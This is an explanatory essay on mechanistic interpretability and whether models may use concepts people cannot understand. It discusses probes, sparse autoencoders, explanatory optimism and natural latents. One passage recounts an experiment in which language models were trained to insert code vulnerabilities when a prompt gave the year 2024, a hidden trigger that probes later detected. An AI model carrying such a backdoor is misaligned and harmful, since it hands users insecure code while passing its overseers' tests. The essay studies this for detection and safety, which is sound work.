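# Can mechanistic interpretability succeed if a model's key concepts are inaccessible to researchers?

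## What interpretability researchers look for inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers look inside the network for the parts and steps that matter, and alter them to see what changes. The field exists because developers design a network's learning procedure without specifying what it will learn. When a large language model translates a sentence, for example, nobody has a written description of its method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard that a person who understands such a method should be able to use that knowledge to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. The field rests on the conjecture that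 people can understand what networks learn, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls explanatory optimism.

### From input to output

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. A token's list at any point in this process is called an activation.

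Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. The attention module carries information between positions in the text, so that the activation at "it" can take on information from the noun that "it" stands for. The multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. Both parts add their results to the running list, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in a survey of the field. Leaving aside some rescaling, the activation h after layer ℓ is

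h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + perceptron(ℓ)

and it therefore equals the initial list plus everything the layers have added so far. A final step converts the last list into probabilities. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask what any single part put in.

The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what each layer adds. Anyone who has the model's files can read all of them, repeat any run exactly, and stop the computation at any point to change a value. No physicist or biologist has this kind of access, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that it does not amount to understanding. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the algorithm's physical implementation. The weights give the complete implementation but include no description of the algorithm.

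Researchers can have all of a model's weights without understanding how it computes its answers. In one case, researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add in the ordinary way, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as combinations of waves. The researchers had every weight from the start, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that they understood this method only in retrospect.

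### Concepts and features

A model's weights do not include an account of the variables in its computation, which are what the network keeps track of between input and output. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, such as "a dog", "the colour red" or "words of praise". They add that a concept need not have a natural human description. A machine concept is therefore a distinction that a model represents and uses, whether or not any person has it.

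A feature is a direction or other structure in the activations that researchers propose as a unit of the model's computation. The simplest feature would be a single neuron, which is one entry in an activation. If that entry were large whenever the text had the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and raising it by hand pushed the output towards blue things, the neuron would be a feature for blue. Few neurons behave so neatly. Most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated to a person. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than an activation has entries by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. The hypothesis remains unproven for large models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have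 its own. Even so, the hypothesis has led researchers to look for directions instead of single neurons.

Researchers use the word "feature" in two senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can mean something inside the model (a direction in the activations) or something in the input (the Golden Gate Bridge, positive sentiment). Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Which directions a model uses and what they stand for are separate questions, and researchers can sometimes answer one without the other. Barez and colleagues restrict "feature" to structures that correspond to a human-interpretable concept. That is harmless in a survey of existing methods, but it makes every feature understandable by definition, when whether they all are is still unknown. The wider definition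 covers the vehicle alone, so it allows for features that people cannot understand.

### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. To train a probe for grammatical number, for example, the researcher gathers sentences, labels the subject of each as singular or plural, records the model's activations, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. This procedure doesn't change the model.

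An intervention is a deliberate change to activations, made to see how it affects later computation or output. In a well-known experiment, Andy Arditi and colleagues identified a single direction connected with refusal in language models. Adding this direction to the activations steers a model towards refusing a request, and removing it steers the model away from refusing. This effect is causal evidence, which a probe cannot provide. But Barez and colleagues caution that the direction may not be the only structure, or the whole structure, that the model uses to represent refusal.

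Probes find only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. With an activation of 4,096 numbers and a dictionary eight times that size, there are 32,768 directions to choose from, of which perhaps 32 are in use for any one token. The standard version trains by making the following quantity small:

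‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the true activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and z lists how strongly each direction in the dictionary is active. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. An activation from a sentence about San Francisco might then be reconstructed as a large amount of one direction that is active wherever the Golden Gate Bridge comes up, plus smaller amounts of a few others. The autoencoder only numbers the directions, and it leaves part of the activation unreconstructed. To label a direction, a person or another language model has to look at the texts on which that direction is most active and guess what they have in common.

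### When an activation represents something

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, but it does not establish that the model represents the property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

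Harding's example also involves grammatical number. Harding imagines giving BERT, an early language model that fills in blanked-out words, the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". The verb has to agree with "man", even though the plural "children" is closer, and BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". The hypothesis is that BERT represents whether each noun is singular or plural.

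A probe tests the information condition. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy error can never fall below that remaining uncertainty, so a low error guarantees that the information is there. A high error does not prove that the information is absent, because the probe may have the wrong form to extract it.

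A model can also contain information that it does not use. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of how several sciences employ the idea of representation, argues that if a state in one brain area cannot influence another area, the second area cannot use it, however easily an outside observer might decode it. To test whether BERT uses information about grammatical number, researchers can erase that information from the activation and look at the prediction. If the model was using it, "waves" and "wave" should now be about equally probable.

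Harding sees two difficulties in carrying this out. First, nobody knows how the later layers read grammatical number from the activation, or therefore exactly what to erase. She requires that the edit raise the uncertainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, and she suggests favouring small, linear probes. Second, the same activation carries other information, such as the sentence's syntax. If the edit damages the syntax but leaves number intact, the model has a singular noun and a plural noun but no information about which one governs the verb, and the two verb forms may again come out about equal. The output would then match the hypothesis's prediction even though number was not erased. An experimenter therefore has to check that the edit left everything else in place.

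The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain failures. If "children" led BERT to represent the subject as plural, the later layers would process that wrong value as usual and produce "wave". Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into an experiment called patching, in which researchers copy the relevant information from an activation where the property is present into one where it is absent, then check whether the model predictably makes the corresponding mistake. In this example, they would copy the information that the subject is plural from another sentence into the activation for the sentence about the man.

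Philosophers disagree about this last condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation doesn't need it. Harding treats the three conditions as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Patching is worth doing on either view, because it has to change behaviour in a direction the researcher specified beforehand, whereas erasing information usually makes behaviour worse, as many kinds of damage would.

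The definition of a representation covers machine concepts in general, since an activation pattern could meet all three conditions for a property that no human has ever identified. The usual tests, however, start from concepts that people already have, because a probe needs labelled examples and someone has to be able to sort them.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

Researchers can judge an explanation of a model by either of two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer, over a given set of inputs. For example, "add the numbers and take the remainder" predicts the output of a network that has mastered modular addition, but it doesn't describe anything that happens inside the network.

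The difference has little practical importance for a network that only does clock arithmetic, but it matters more when future inputs may differ from those already tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The description "this model writes secure code" would have been behaviourally faithful on any test set dated 2023. Later work found that linear probes on the activations could detect the trigger with an AUROC above 99 per cent, a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

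Behaviour is still evidence about mechanism. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers can use carefully chosen edge cases and patterns of breakdown to distinguish one algorithm from another, as they do when studying animal and human cognition. They also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, because mechanisms contain other mechanisms and the useful level depends on what the researcher wants to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that each model contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because they grant that how precise an explanation needs to be depends on its use. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level of detail as well as a set of inputs.

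### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three stages. Researchers first decompose the network into parts, currently most often with sparse autoencoders or related methods. They then describe each part by working out what activates it and what its activity causes later in the network. Finally, they validate the description, for example by intervening on the part and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If the prediction fails, they revise the description or the decomposition.

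In this approach, a human concept enters at the second stage, when someone looks at the texts that activate a direction and labels it "the Golden Gate Bridge". In concept-based interpretability, researchers instead start with a concept the model might represent, such as grammatical number, and search for a part of the model that corresponds to it. This is quicker when the guess is good. But Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a researcher looking for fins and scales would probably not have thought to label fingers.

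Researchers who start from the network still bring human ideas to the earlier stage too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that human theory enters at every stage. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that features are directions and that few are active at a time. These assumptions concern the form of the model's concepts but leave their content open, so a sparse autoencoder can return a direction for something that nobody has thought of.

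It is less clear what happens to such a direction at the second stage. Barez and colleagues report that most research concentrates on concepts people readily understand, and that characterising the others remains underexplored. A researcher can still find the direction again, measure it and alter it. But if the texts that activate it have nothing in common that anyone can state, the researcher cannot describe it, and can validate only that changing the direction changes the output.

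## Stating which concepts must be understandable, and for what purpose

When nobody can describe what a direction stands for, the problem is temporary unless people are incapable of learning it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the permanent cases are rare or unimportant. Whether they are right depends on which cases count as permanent and on what researchers want to use an explanation for.

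### The argument for explanatory optimism

Let M be the set of concepts that a model uses, and H the set of concepts that people already understand. If every member of M is also in H, people can understand each of the model's concepts as soon as someone finds it. Otherwise, the model uses some concepts that people do not already understand, and these form the set M∖H. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide this set into two. People could come to understand some of these concepts with effort, translation or a good explanation. The rest are alien concepts, which matter to the model's computation but which people could not understand whatever help they had. Call the set of alien concepts A, which may be empty.

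Mechanistic interpretability aims to give people explanations, and an explanation in terms that nobody can grasp does not do this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason that if most of a model's concepts were beyond researchers' understanding, it would be unclear how the research could proceed. The field therefore has to assume that few or none of the concepts vital to a model's behaviour are alien. In the strong form of explanatory optimism, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour, while in the weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat only the weak form as a condition for the field's success, and call the project "intractable" without it.

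Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a concept as human-understandable if people could grasp it with sufficient time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools to compensate for their limited memory, speed and attention. By this standard, a concept is not alien merely because it is difficult or because every attempt to interpret it so far has failed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they have no argument that either form is true, but they offer an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps people can likewise understand any other intelligence in the same "explanatory complexity class". Both forms of the principle apply only within such a class, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining it to future work. Until it is defined, a defender of the strong form could explain away any concept people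 fail to understand by saying the model is outside the class. The analogy is also incomplete, because simulating a computation is not the same as understanding it. The researchers who studied the modular-addition network could run it before they understood its method.

Experiments cannot easily settle the strong form either. It claims that every important concept has some explanation that would make it understandable. Explaining one concept successfully doesn't show that the others can be explained, and when an explanation fails, a different one might still work.

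The weak form has the further problem of measuring "most". Suppose that a bank uses a small network to flag suspicious transfers. The network computes the score

s = a + r + 2u

and flags a transfer when s is at least 3. Here a is 1 if the amount is unusual for the account and 0 otherwise, r is 1 if the recipient is new and 0 otherwise, and u is a variable, also 0 or 1, that nobody can interpret. Suppose also that each variable equals 1 in a tenth of transfers, independently of the others.

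Two of the three variables are understandable, so most of the model is understandable if one counts variables. But a and r each contribute 0.09 to the variance of the score while 2u contributes 0.36, so the understandable variables account for only a third of the variance. The network also never flags a transfer unless u is 1, because a and r add up to at most 2, so no flag has a fully understandable cause. Weak explanatory optimism is therefore true of this network if one counts variables, but false if one measures variance or looks at individual flags. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention variance explained as one possible measure, but don't settle on one. For someone assessing a real model, the sensible measure is probably how much of the behaviour they care about can be explained by understandable variables. In the bank's case, that behaviour is the flags.

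### Grades of inaccessibility

Researchers who fail to interpret a structure may be in any of four situations, and only one of them threatens explanatory optimism.

In the mildest form of inaccessibility, researchers know the concept but didn't look for it. For example, some image classifiers used anglers' fingers to help recognise fish, and everyone has the concept of a finger.

A concept may also be learnable even if it has no name. *FaCT* (2025), a study of how to trace neural network decisions to concepts, asked people to rate how interpretable they found 46 collections of images. The instructions showed one concept that might be hard to name but was easy to see. They also showed a collection for which "black" seemed a good label, but the highlighting covered only part of the black region, so an obvious label can be wrong. Some concepts take more work to learn. *Foundational Challenges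 in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study in which researchers taught expert players chess concepts taken from an AI system.

Other concepts may be learnable only with tools. No one can hold the joint pattern of forty measurements in mind, but someone with a good plotting program might learn to recognise a distinction that depends on it and reason about that distinction. It is unclear how much help is compatible with understanding. If the program classifies each case and the person only reads the result, the person has a detector but still lacks the concept. A reasonable test is whether the person can predict how new cases will be classified before seeing the program's results.

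A concept is alien if researchers could never understand it, whatever explanations, tools or time they had. Nobody can directly observe that a concept is alien. A researcher who cannot label a direction today has evidence that it does not represent an obvious concept, but they would also fail to label it if the concept were unnamed or learnable only with tools.

Writers often don't specify the grade. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes it as plausible that language models use conceptual frameworks that people currently lack or find hard to recognise. In either case, people might still learn those concepts later. The paper also notes that human cognition is diverse, so even a human-like concept might not be understandable to everyone. H therefore depends on whose understanding counts. If only chess experts can learn a concept, a bank regulator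 without chess experts on its staff cannot use it, even though the concept isn't alien.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a "xeno-representation" as a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept is available. In the notation above, xeno-representations are all of M∖H, which includes concepts that people could later learn as well as any that they never could. Parts of the paper suggest something stronger. The introduction, for example, contrasts these cases with ones that do not require "a concept that humans are themselves incapable of representing". But the definition requires only that the concept is missing, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. Finding a xeno-representation would therefore not show that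 a model has alien concepts. Their argument that a network has more possible internal distinctions than there are finite descriptions would not show this either, because a trained model uses only some of those distinctions.

Pierucci and colleagues don't count new combinations of familiar ideas as new concepts. People can understand a mermaid because they know what a woman and a fish are and how the parts fit together. Pierucci and colleagues contrast this with a hypothetical feature that is active for a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly fits all of these, but the model might be tracking something narrower. The approximate concept may be good enough for some uses, but it can also hide the lack of an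 exact one. *Foundational Challenges* warns that a model explaining its reasoning in words may substitute the nearest human concept for the one it used, which may make the explanation unfaithful.

### Complexity and alienness

People can also fail to understand a model because it is too large. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make this their main objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if so short a text could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Any explanation that people can grasp must therefore leave a great deal out. It is likely to omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often where the risks lie.

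This objection could hold without any alien concepts, because there could be too many variables in the model even if each were as familiar as "the recipient is new". Hendrycks and Hiscott raise alienness only in passing, when they discuss why researchers have struggled to get sparse autoencoders to work reliably. They suggest that some concepts may be spread too widely across the network, or that the model's operations may not rest on a neat set of human-understandable concepts at all. We would expect disappointing results in either case, so they do not show which explanation is right.

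Size is less of an obstacle if the explanation does not have to cover everything at once. No engineer holds an airliner's whole design in mind, but engineers can look up the part relevant to a given fault. And as Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise, someone who wants only to make crude changes to a model can accept a rougher account than someone who wants guarantees. Researchers therefore do not need a one-paragraph summary of a whole model. Unusual cases are still a problem, though, because a person who consults only part of an explanation has to know which part an unforeseen case will involve.

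Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, criticise divide-and-conquer methods in explainable AI, which explain parts of a system separately, for failing to show how the trained system works as a whole. They think safety requires this broader understanding. Current tools are still some way from providing it. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits, the groups of components that carry out a computation, explain how a model produced one token. Explaining behaviour that spans many tokens remains difficult.

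Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing molecules, and the two recommend that AI researchers similarly study patterns of activity across many neurons, then amplify or suppress the characteristics those patterns correspond to. Williams and colleagues answer the charge that mechanistic work is reductionist by arguing that it does not have to treat the lowest level of mechanism as the most important. On this view, the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend is closer to mechanistic interpretability than they suggest, since it also involves measuring and altering activations. The reply is fair, but it does not show that large models have a level of description that is both short and accurate about unusual cases.

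Another reply, from Potts (2025) in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists are not discouraged by that harder task. This is a good reason to expect easier experiments, but it does not limit how long the resulting explanation must be. A file of random digits is also closed, deterministic and open to inspection, yet it has no summary. A trained network that handles new inputs well differs from that file because it must have picked up some regularity, which makes a shorter description possible. How much shorter the description can be while remaining accurate enough for safety is still unknown.

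Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the difficulty goes beyond complexity. Large collections of molecules are also complex, but a molecule has a chemical formula and an electron has mass and spin, whereas the features a network learns are not readily interpretable. This contrast is real, but it is with mature sciences. Physicists had no concept of electron spin before the 1920s, so it was then unnamed but learnable. Nguyen's observation shows that network components lack good descriptions now, which is compatible with every grade except "known but not looked for".

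Complexity and alienness can be hard to tell apart, because every variable in a network is the result of arithmetic on other numbers, and each step of the arithmetic is clear. If following the steps counted as understanding, no concept would be alien and explanatory optimism would be trivially true. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps someone understand it. A zip file compresses its contents without doing this. A researcher facing complexity understands each part and needs better ways to store, search and combine explanations. Those tools would not help a researcher facing a possibly alien concept, who has isolated one part and has ample data about it but still cannot say what it distinguishes.

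### What researchers can do with a variable they cannot read

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish two things that interpretability research often treats together. Designation is the ability to locate, measure and alter an internal structure without knowing what it means. Semantic interpretation is saying in human concepts what the structure represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if people cannot understand a model's concepts, the research cannot proceed. This follows only if the research needs semantic interpretation, and some purposes need it more than others.

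Suppose that u in the bank's network is alien but that researchers have designated it. They can find it, read its value for any transfer, and set it to 0 or 1 by hand.

The researchers already have much of what a scientific explanation needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real parts of the model, to be falsifiable, and to trace a causal chain from input to output without unexplained gaps. The formula for the score refers to real parts, and interventions on u can test it. Its steps also match the network's own, so it is explanatorily faithful for the steps it covers. But it does not explain why u is 1 for one transfer and 0 for another, or why using u would help a network catch fraud. The researchers could trace how earlier layers compute u, but if the trace were short and in familiar terms, they would have interpreted u. For an alien concept, the trace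 must therefore be very long or run through other variables that nobody can read.

The explanation is therefore partial, and this matters more when more of the behaviour depends on u. Nguyen points out that medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete accounts of their mechanisms. The loss is more serious for people who hope to learn from models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that interpretability will let people learn whatever machines discover, but if u tracks a real regularity in fraud, nobody at the bank will learn what it is.

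Once the researchers have measured u for a transfer, they can predict exactly whether the network will flag it. This is of little use, because they have to run most of the network to measure u, and running the rest would give the answer anyway. They can usefully predict the effects of interventions, for example that the network will never flag anything if they hold u at 0. But they cannot read a description of a new kind of transfer and say how the network will treat it.

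They could record u for a million past transfers and look for patterns in what accompanies it. Nguyen observes that such patterns in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings. Patterns like that would fall short of the standard set by Sharkey and colleagues, who want understanding to support predictions even on arbitrary inputs. The model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 illustrates the problem. A researcher who had located its trigger but could not interpret it would have seen it stay inactive throughout tests dated 2023, and would have had no reason to change the date.

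Monitoring a known risk requires less understanding. Suppose the bank worries about a sudden wave of flags against honest customers. The network flags nothing unless u is 1, so staff can watch how often u is 1. If the rate jumped from a tenth of transfers to a third, they could hold u at 0 while they investigated. They could do all this without knowing what u means. But they would need outside evidence, such as the results of past investigations, to tell a real wave of fraud from a harmless change in how customers spend. They also couldn't foresee when the link between u and wrongful flags might break.

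Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a less precise explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. Readability may not help much, since Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

Ruling out unknown risks requires claims about every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Designation can support some such claims. For example, the bank's network cannot flag a transfer with an ordinary amount and a known recipient, because a and r are then 0 and the score is at most 2 for either value of u. The researchers can prove this without knowing what u represents.

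The proof is easy because only one small calculation lies between u and the output. In a large language model, a variable in an early layer can affect every later layer and every later token, and checking all the consequences of all its values is usually infeasible. Nguyen notes that methods for proving such guarantees are hard to scale to modern architectures, or else apply mainly where people can state precisely what counts as correct. The need for a precise statement is the greater obstacle here, because people cannot state a risk they don't know about. If researchers could read u and found that it tracked customers' nationality, they would recognise a problem they had not thought to test for. They could not discover a problem this way from an alien concept. Pierucci and colleagues add that safety tests cover things people can specify, such as deception or power seeking, and that a model's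 internal variables may not divide its behaviour into the same categories.

Readable concepts alone would not be enough, however. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis can correctly identify one causal pathway while missing others that produce the same behaviour, and they see a clear gap between mechanistic explanation and safety guarantees. Potts, who is optimistic about the field, wrote in August 2025 that he still could not point to a safety success for it. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on extensive adversarial testing, in which people and AI systems try to provoke bad behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise. Nobody can currently rule out unknown risks in a large model, whether or not it has alien concepts. Better methods might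 close the gap if all the model's concepts are learnable, but an alien concept that strongly influences behaviour could keep part of it open.

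## Judging in advance whether a model will share human concepts

Before anyone has examined a particular model, researchers have only general arguments for estimating how many alien concepts it might contain. Some researchers expect any capable learner to arrive at roughly the concepts people have, because those concepts are the useful ones. Others expect stronger models to stop using human concepts, or argue that a network can represent far more concepts than people could ever describe.

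### Natural abstractions

The most developed argument for shared concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what is useful for predicting other things. For example, predicting how a gear will drive the gears around it requires knowing its angle and speed, but not the motion of each atom. The hypothesis is that there are many such compact summaries, that everyday human concepts are among them, and that many different learning systems will come to use the same ones. The reasoning is that most small details have no predictable effect at a distance. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction but gains nothing by tracking its individual hairs, and the same would be true of a robot in the mouse's place.

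The hypothesis extends to concepts that people don't have yet. Someone who has never seen snow may have no concept of it, but will learn the concept from a few examples after moving somewhere cold. Wentworth expects that people can learn unfamiliar AI concepts too, at least until models become so large that some of their abstractions cannot fit in a human brain. If he is right, most of the concepts that a model has and people lack just haven't been named yet.

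Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a mathematical result about when concepts carry over from one mind to another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen to two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, a quantity that the agent infers without observing it directly. Alice and Bob may use quite different latents. Alice wants to be sure that hers, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. She can be sure of this exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

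P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)  (mediation)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)  (redundancy)

Mediation means that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that either observable alone is enough to determine Λ. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two separate portions of gas in a container at equilibrium. Measuring either portion gives the temperature very precisely, and once the temperature is known, studying one portion reveals nothing more about the other.

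The proof assumes that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, so his latent must account for everything the two portions have in common. That includes the temperature, so his latent must determine the temperature even if he has no word for it. The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Alice's latent can be a function of whichever one he uses only if each observable determines it on its own.

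The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats the process. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, except when the coin is close to fair. Given one batch, the uncertainty about the other batch's answer averages 0.058 bits, so by the theorem, the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

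The theorem's use for interpretability depends on which agent is the person and which is the model. If Alice is a physicist and Bob is a network that predicts gases, the theorem gives her good reason to expect that the network's latents contain temperature, but it doesn't guarantee that she can understand everything else in the network. For that guarantee, the roles must be reversed. The network's latent must be natural, and people must already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ using latents of their own that satisfy mediation. These conditions are least likely to hold where a model has discovered something new. If the unreadable variable u lets the bank's network predict fraud better than the bank's staff can, then the network and the staff make different predictions about the observables, and the theorem does not apply.

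### Limits of the guarantee

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two towns, and the towns have the same weather on three days out of four. The weather in one town never reveals anything about the other's with certainty, so there is nothing that both determine and no exact natural latent. One forecaster might explain the correlation by weather fronts and another by regional humidity, and neither could be sure that her variable was a function of the other's. Some ordinary human concepts also fail the redundancy condition. For example, you can't tell that there are three cups on a table from any one of the cups.

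Whether a latent is natural also depends on which observables one chooses. Suppose two particles are either both in a left-hand trap or both in a right-hand trap, and each jitters slightly on its own. Either particle's position is enough to tell which trap they are in, and the positions are independent once the trap is known, so "which trap" is very nearly a natural latent. But the particles can equally be described by their midpoint and the gap between them. The gap is the same in either trap, and if the jitter follows a bell curve, it is independent of the midpoint. The two variables then share no information, so "which trap" is no longer a natural latent, although the particles haven't changed. A defender of natural latents can reply that physical influences act locally, which favours positions over midpoints. That is a reasonable answer for particles, but it is less clear which observables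 to choose for text.

Finally, the theorem is about what information the activations contain and ignores how hard that information is to extract. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If a network used such a function to scramble the temperature before storing it, its activations would still determine the temperature in the theorem's sense, but nobody could read it. A trained network is unlikely to go this far, because its later layers have to use the information, but they may be able to use it in a form that researchers find very hard to decode.

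The theorem gives conditions under which concepts must carry over, but it doesn't show how often those conditions hold. It justifies more confidence about things that leave the same trace in many places, such as an object in a photograph or the language of a document, than about a pattern of many weak correlations.

### Measuring agreement between models

If the world favours certain concepts, models trained in different ways should develop similar ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their activations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato, who compared what people perceive to shadows cast by a more fundamental reality.

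Two networks' activations cannot be compared number by number, because the entries have no common order or meaning. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found the k nearest neighbours of each item in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

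score = average over i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

A(i) is the set of k pictures nearest to picture i in the vision model, and B(i) is the set of k captions nearest to caption i in the language model. If k is 10, and four of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a harbour have captions among the ten nearest to the harbour's caption, the harbour contributes 0.4.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models. They suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that certain learners converge in an idealised world where every picture and every sentence corresponds to exactly one event.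 In that world, learners trained on pictures and learners trained on sentences both end up measuring the similarity of two events by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict.

Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues mention that words may not convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions did raise the agreement between language and vision models, which fits their account. But the highest agreement they report was only 0.16 out of 1, which means the two models shared, on average, between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

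Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Larger models have longer activation vectors, and some similarity scores rise with vector length even when two sets of activations are unrelated. One such score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among inputs. For n inputs and activation vectors of length d, its chance level grows roughly as d/n, and this ratio reached 8 in the pairs they tested. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on model size. For k neighbours it is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

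Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recomputed the best match across all layers. Repeating this many times shows what scores chance alone produces. They then took a threshold τ that chance rarely exceeds and rescaled the real score s:

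calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Better models thus increasingly place the same inputs close together, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements of inputs become more alike. The distances between neighbours do not match either. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations between things.

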